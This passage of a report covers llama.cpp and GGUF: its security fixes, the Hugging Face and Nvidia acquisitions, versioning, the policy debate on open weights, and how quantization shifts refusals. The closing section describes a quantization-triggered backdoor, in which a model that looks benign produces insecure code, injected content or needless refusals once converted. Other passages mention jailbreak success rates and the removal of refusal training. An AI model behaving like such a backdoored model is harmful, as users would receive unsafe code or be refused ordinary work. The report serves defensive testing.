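The next serious case was in llama-cpp-python, a separate package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The chat template in a GGUF file is a small program, and the package ran it without restrictions, so a model file could run any command on the computer that loaded it. Security researcher Patrick Peng reported this in spring 2024, and the package's next version ran templates in a sandbox that blocks such commands. llama.cpp was not affected because it did not execute templates at the time.

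The developers repaired the GGUF reader again in July 2025, after someone found that sizes in a file could add up to a number too large for the program to store. That repair missed some cases, and they fixed a closely related flaw in early 2026. In the same period they fixed a worse flaw in the feature that splits a model across several machines. It let an attacker who could reach one of those machines over the network take it over without a password. The project's documentation had long warned against using this feature on an open network.

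All of these have been fixed in the original code, but people who use llama.cpp through another program remain exposed until that program adds the fixes. A project with a heavily changed copy of ggml may have to adapt them by hand. Some of the danger is unrelated to bugs. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found large numbers of Ollama servers open to the public internet, mostly because of how their owners had configured them.

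### Joining Hugging Face

On 20 February 2026 ggml.ai announced that it was joining Hugging Face, whose site is the main source of GGUF files. The company's own site, *GGML*, describes the move as an acquisition by Hugging Face.

The announcement promised that Gerganov and his team would keep working full time on ggml and llama.cpp, with full autonomy over technical decisions and the community, and that the projects would stay open source. Hugging Face would provide long-term funding and other resources. It also wanted near "single-click" compatibility with Transformers, its Python library, in which most developers first publish the code for a new model. That might prevent some conversion errors, because fewer people would have to rewrite a model by hand. Willison was optimistic because Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

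Neither company disclosed the price, how many people moved or the terms of their contracts. They also did not set up a foundation or an outside board that could hold Hugging Face to its promises. ggml.ai kept a notice on its website that it might one day sell extensions under a commercial licence.

### Nvidia

Just over six months later, on 3 September 2026, Nvidia's head announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The first six digits are the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a programme to retain employees.

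The deal has not closed, so for now the team at Hugging Face does not work for Nvidia. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the deal still needed regulatory clearance. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told people that Nvidia's recent upheaval had not derailed it. (Huang left the top job on 12 November and was back on 1 December.) The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would gain control of a basic distribution point for AI and could use it against rivals, according to a Reuters report summarized in October in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

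Hugging Face used to be careful about who invested in it. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested alongside Nvidia in 2023, and in late 2025 Hugging Face reportedly turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026).

Huang promised that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it, and that it would go on supporting other makers' hardware. He did not mention llama.cpp. Unlike a website, llama.cpp gets much of its value from running well on chips that compete with Nvidia's. If the deal goes through, Nvidia will employ the people who review the code for AMD's and Intel's cards and decide what to work on next. It could technically keep Huang's promise while supporting those cards a few months later than its own, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had intended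 the delay.

The MIT licence lets anyone fork llama.cpp, which gives defenders of the deal a good answer to the fear that Nvidia might close it. The licence gives less protection against slow neglect. Copying the 378,000 lines takes a minute, but a fork's maintainers would then have to add new models every few weeks, review other people's changes and fix security flaws. Gerganov and others who know the code best would be on Nvidia's payroll, perhaps with a share of that $1 billion as a reason to stay.

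Kawrakow has maintained a fork since 2024, which shows how much one expert can manage, but it does not properly support AMD's or Apple's graphics chips, so it would not help the people with most to lose. Ollama could take over the work, since it has money and some experience of running its own engine. Nvidia's rivals have the strongest motive. AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Arm and IBM already provide hardware support for ggml, as Nvidia does, and presumably have engineers who know their own part of it. They would have to share the cost of the common parts, such as tokenizers and model definitions, which give none of them an advantage over the others. A joint fork seems feasible, but it would probably start only after the neglect had become obvious, and its users would still download most of their models from a site that Nvidia owned.

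### Version 1.0.0

For its first three and a half years, llama.cpp had no ordinary version numbers. The project published builds almost continuously and numbered them in sequence, so Debian's copy from January 2026 is build 7593. Any update could change or remove a function that another program relied on. Libraries in Debian's public directories must meet stability requirements, so Debian kept ggml in a private one, as ckastner, who works on the package, explained to the developers.

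On 13 November 2026 the team released version 1.0.0 of both llama.cpp and ggml. Bevenius (2026) announced the release with Gerganov and a colleague in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*. From then on, the first number in the version is meant to change whenever an update breaks compatibility. Until it changes, a program that compiled before should still compile, and a program that is already compiled should work with the new library without recompiling. Before the release, the developers removed old functions that they no longer wanted to support, according to ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0*.

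That leaves open which functions the rules cover, which ckastner had already asked the developers. The latest release, version 1.1.1 of 4 December, adds support for Qwen4-35B-A3B and for a model from Amazon with 1.1 trillion weights. It also renames and rearranges some functions in an extension file called llama-ext.h, so programs that used them need changes. The first number of the version is still 1, so the promise evidently does not cover that file.

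## The dispute over releasing model weights, 2023 to 2026

On 6 June 2023, three months after the LLaMA leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They complained that anyone in the world could now get LLaMA "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Sen. Hawley, 2023). As an example, they said that LLaMA had written a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money to get out of trouble, a request ChatGPT had refused.

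The senators granted that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. They objected that a company can update a model and respond to abuse when the model runs on its own servers, but not once it is on other people's computers. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* thought the letter endangered open-source AI.

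The letter discusses the file's availability on BitTorrent and its possible use by criminals without mentioning llama.cpp or running models on home computers. In early March, that would have overlooked an obstacle, because Meta's own code needed Nvidia hardware, but by June llama.cpp had mostly removed it.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, were more concerned with future models. They accepted that openness had mostly done good in software, but argued that some future models might be dangerous enough for the risks of open release to outweigh the benefits, and that developers could let researchers study such models in other ways. This argument applies whether or not people can run the models at home, since a model that dangerous would also be dangerous on a rented server.

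The case for concern about releasing weights, as it applies to llama.cpp, rests on four claims: nobody can recall weights once they are released; cheap local inference lets more people use them; the provider's monitoring, account bans and updates don't reach those people; and the models they can run are capable enough to add serious harm.

### Recall and monitoring

Few people dispute that weights cannot be recalled once released, as happened with LLaMA's after the leak. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter in favour of open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control. Old models become less appealing as better ones appear, but this does little to address worries about a particular piece of dangerous knowledge, which a five-year-old model can supply as well as a new one.

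Local use does escape monitoring, because llama.cpp doesn't report prompts to the model's developer. Its MIT licence also sets no limits on what people use it for. The only safeguard that comes with the model file is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is weak. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that anyone who has the weights can remove this training directly. Kaya's experiments used copies modified in this way.

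How much society loses depends on how well providers' monitoring works, and it is far from perfect. The senators' letter listed malware, phishing and fraud that people had produced with ChatGPT, and a banned user can open another account. But a provider that notices abuse can act on it, whereas nobody may ever learn what someone asked a model on a laptop. That also makes the harm from local models hard for either side to measure.

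### Who gains access

Anyone with a credit card can rent a server by the hour and run a released model on it, with or without llama.cpp, so the lack of a suitable laptop would be unlikely to stop a well-organized group planning something serious.

Renting a server leaves a payment record, and the company that owns the server can close the account. Running a model locally removes both obstacles, so it mostly helps people with little money or technical skill and people who badly want to go unnoticed. These include small-time fraudsters, as well as patients and journalists with good reasons for privacy.

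The shortage of memory chips in 2026 makes wider access harder. Demand from data centres has made phones and computers more expensive, and local inference needs memory more than anything else. But the shortage affects only new purchases, and a laptop that ran a 7-billion-weight model in March 2023 can run a much better one of the same size today.

The largest open models, which worry people most, are the ones llama.cpp does least to make accessible. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at roughly 930 GB, would need about thirty gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each. People will mostly run models that large on servers, where llama.cpp matters less because other software works well.

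### How capable the local models are

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost under $2,500. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

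That estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch does not appear to have updated it. Epoch has updated its figure for the most capable open models of any size, most of which would not fit on such a card. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The true gap is probably larger, according to Epoch's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, because closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

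The estimated lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability. Hedlin (2026) cites that estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* as a reason for the US to develop safer open models of its own.

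If the models that run on one gaming card still trail the most capable models by about a year or less, then when a company withholds a model because of a dangerous ability, something similar will run on a gaming PC before long, provided that someone releases it. The delay could still help a lot, for instance by giving software makers time to fix flaws.

Whether local models are capable enough to cause serious harm depends on the kind of harm. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. General benchmarks don't show whether a model running on one graphics card could contribute materially to such an incident, so these models would have to be tested on the relevant tasks.

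Fraud requires much less capability than a catastrophe. In 2023, LLaMA could already write a letter posing as a son in trouble, but a fraudster could write one in ten minutes without it. A model adds more when it writes ten thousand such letters, each fitted to its victim, and answers the replies. The claim about capability is therefore easiest to support for cheap, high-volume crime, and much less certain for catastrophes.

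### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. The fraudster who can write his own letters illustrates this idea. The paper also discusses local inference as one of the properties that set open models apart.

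The 2024 paper "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show how much risk the model adds, known as the marginal risk. They should then consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. A phishing message written by a model, for example, still has to get past a mail filter. Finally, they should state their assumptions and what remains uncertain. The paper applied this method to published studies of misuse and found that most had not shown a marginal risk.

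This is a good standard, but it has a weakness when releases come one after another, because each new model may add very little risk compared with what is already public while the total risk grows a lot. The studies the paper examined were also about models far weaker than those of late 2026.

The benefits of local inference are easier to demonstrate. A clinic can summarize patients' notes without sending them to another company. A business that has built a product around a model can keep using it after the developer stops supporting it, and no provider can raise the price. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which they need to do to measure the effects of quantization.

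The 2026 open letter adds that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Defenders could often get a closed model instead, but they would need the provider's permission and might not be allowed to study everything they wanted.

### Policy, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, under President Biden, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It wanted the government to collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The models it considered are now old.

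By July 2026 the argument in Washington was largely about China, whose companies make most of the strongest open models. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials and US laboratories were lobbying to shut Chinese models out. Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared three days after that interview, and Huang later said he had coauthored it. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credited Microsoft with shepherding it. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. It doesn't mention China. It also says little about individuals with laptops, since its examples are mostly organizations such as startups, universities and hospitals.

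Hugging Face, by then Gerganov's employer, was among the first 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both offer mostly closed models. The list had more than 270 signatories when Microsoft closed it.

Anthropic did not sign at the time. It said it opposed a ban on open weights, but Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that its position would ban everything that makes such models good. Companies throughout the dispute have commercial interests in it. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests are a reason to check the companies' arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

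The US government has so far been fairly friendly to American open models. In August, Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reported that they were exempt from the administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argued for a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for open weights.

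Three broader bills were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them without singling out open weights. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. That approval would be the regulator's last chance to intervene with an open model, whereas it could still correct a mistake with a closed model by ordering changes later.

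The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If this liability covered downloaded copies, a developer would be responsible for copies it could neither monitor nor update, and might well decide not to release its weights. The revised FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards.

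These measures target model developers, so they would not directly restrict llama.cpp. They also could not easily stop a Chinese company from posting weights on a server outside the US.

Gerganov has mostly stayed out of the dispute. His public statements are about efficient code, the quality of local models and the work of maintaining the project, and he does not appear to have addressed misuse. This is common among developers of general-purpose tools, and llama.cpp cannot reliably distinguish a novelist from a fraudster. But his view would be valuable because few people have done more to make local inference easy.

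### Refusals after compression

Developers usually test a model's safety at full precision, while people at home usually run a copy compressed by rounding the model's weights. If the rounding changes which requests the model refuses, the test results may not apply to the copy.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) gave harmful requests to six models of up to about 7 billion weights, in several GGUF formats and two 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the largest change for any model, in either direction, and the number of compressed copies that failed the study's wider safety checks.

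| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusals (percentage points) | Copies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

The GGUF formats at 4 bits and above did well, but the 2-bit format, Q2_K, did not. Ordinary quality scores did not reliably reveal the problem. The Q2_K copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly better than the original on a measure of text quality, but its refusals fell by 12 points on the study's direct refusal measure.

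No people checked the labels, though a second judge model agreed with about 90% of those it reviewed. Refusals are hard to count, and for the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, the judge's count differed by 65 points from a count based on matching text patterns.

Kaya looked more closely at three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The main 4-bit copies came from MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, and two of them behaved differently from their originals. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at spotting harm.

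Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights or replacing them with random noise. Individual runs moved by several points, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding, and two files of the same size could behave differently. Copies in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format showed neither shift, although an MLX copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the same number of bits per weight did shift.

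Both studies are fairly reassuring about Q4_K_M, at least for small models, but neither justifies assuming that a 4-bit copy is fine. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often several small models refused 250 harmless prompts. The average rate barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No change at 8 bits was statistically significant.

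Changes like these make little difference to a determined criminal, who can remove the refusals anyway, but they matter more to a school or small business that chose a model because its developer had tested it.

### Models that misbehave only once compressed

Those changes were accidental effects of rounding, but Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can cause such changes on purpose by publishing a model that looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves once converted to GGUF. They demonstrated this with three models and nine k-quant formats. Depending on the case, the compressed model wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker into its answers or refused ordinary requests. The rate of insecure code differed by as much as 88.7 percentage points between the compressed and full-precision versions.

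The person who makes the GGUF file may be honest. Volunteers convert many popular models for other people to download, and in this scenario they would spread the bad behaviour without knowing it. A checksum would not help, because it confirms only that a file has not changed since its publication, and nobody has altered this one.

The file to test is therefore the one people will run. This is tedious, since a popular model may come in a dozen formats and testing one doesn't cover the others. A developer could reduce the work by publishing a few GGUF files itself and testing those before release. Government evaluators who want to know how an open model will behave on home computers would need to test those files too.
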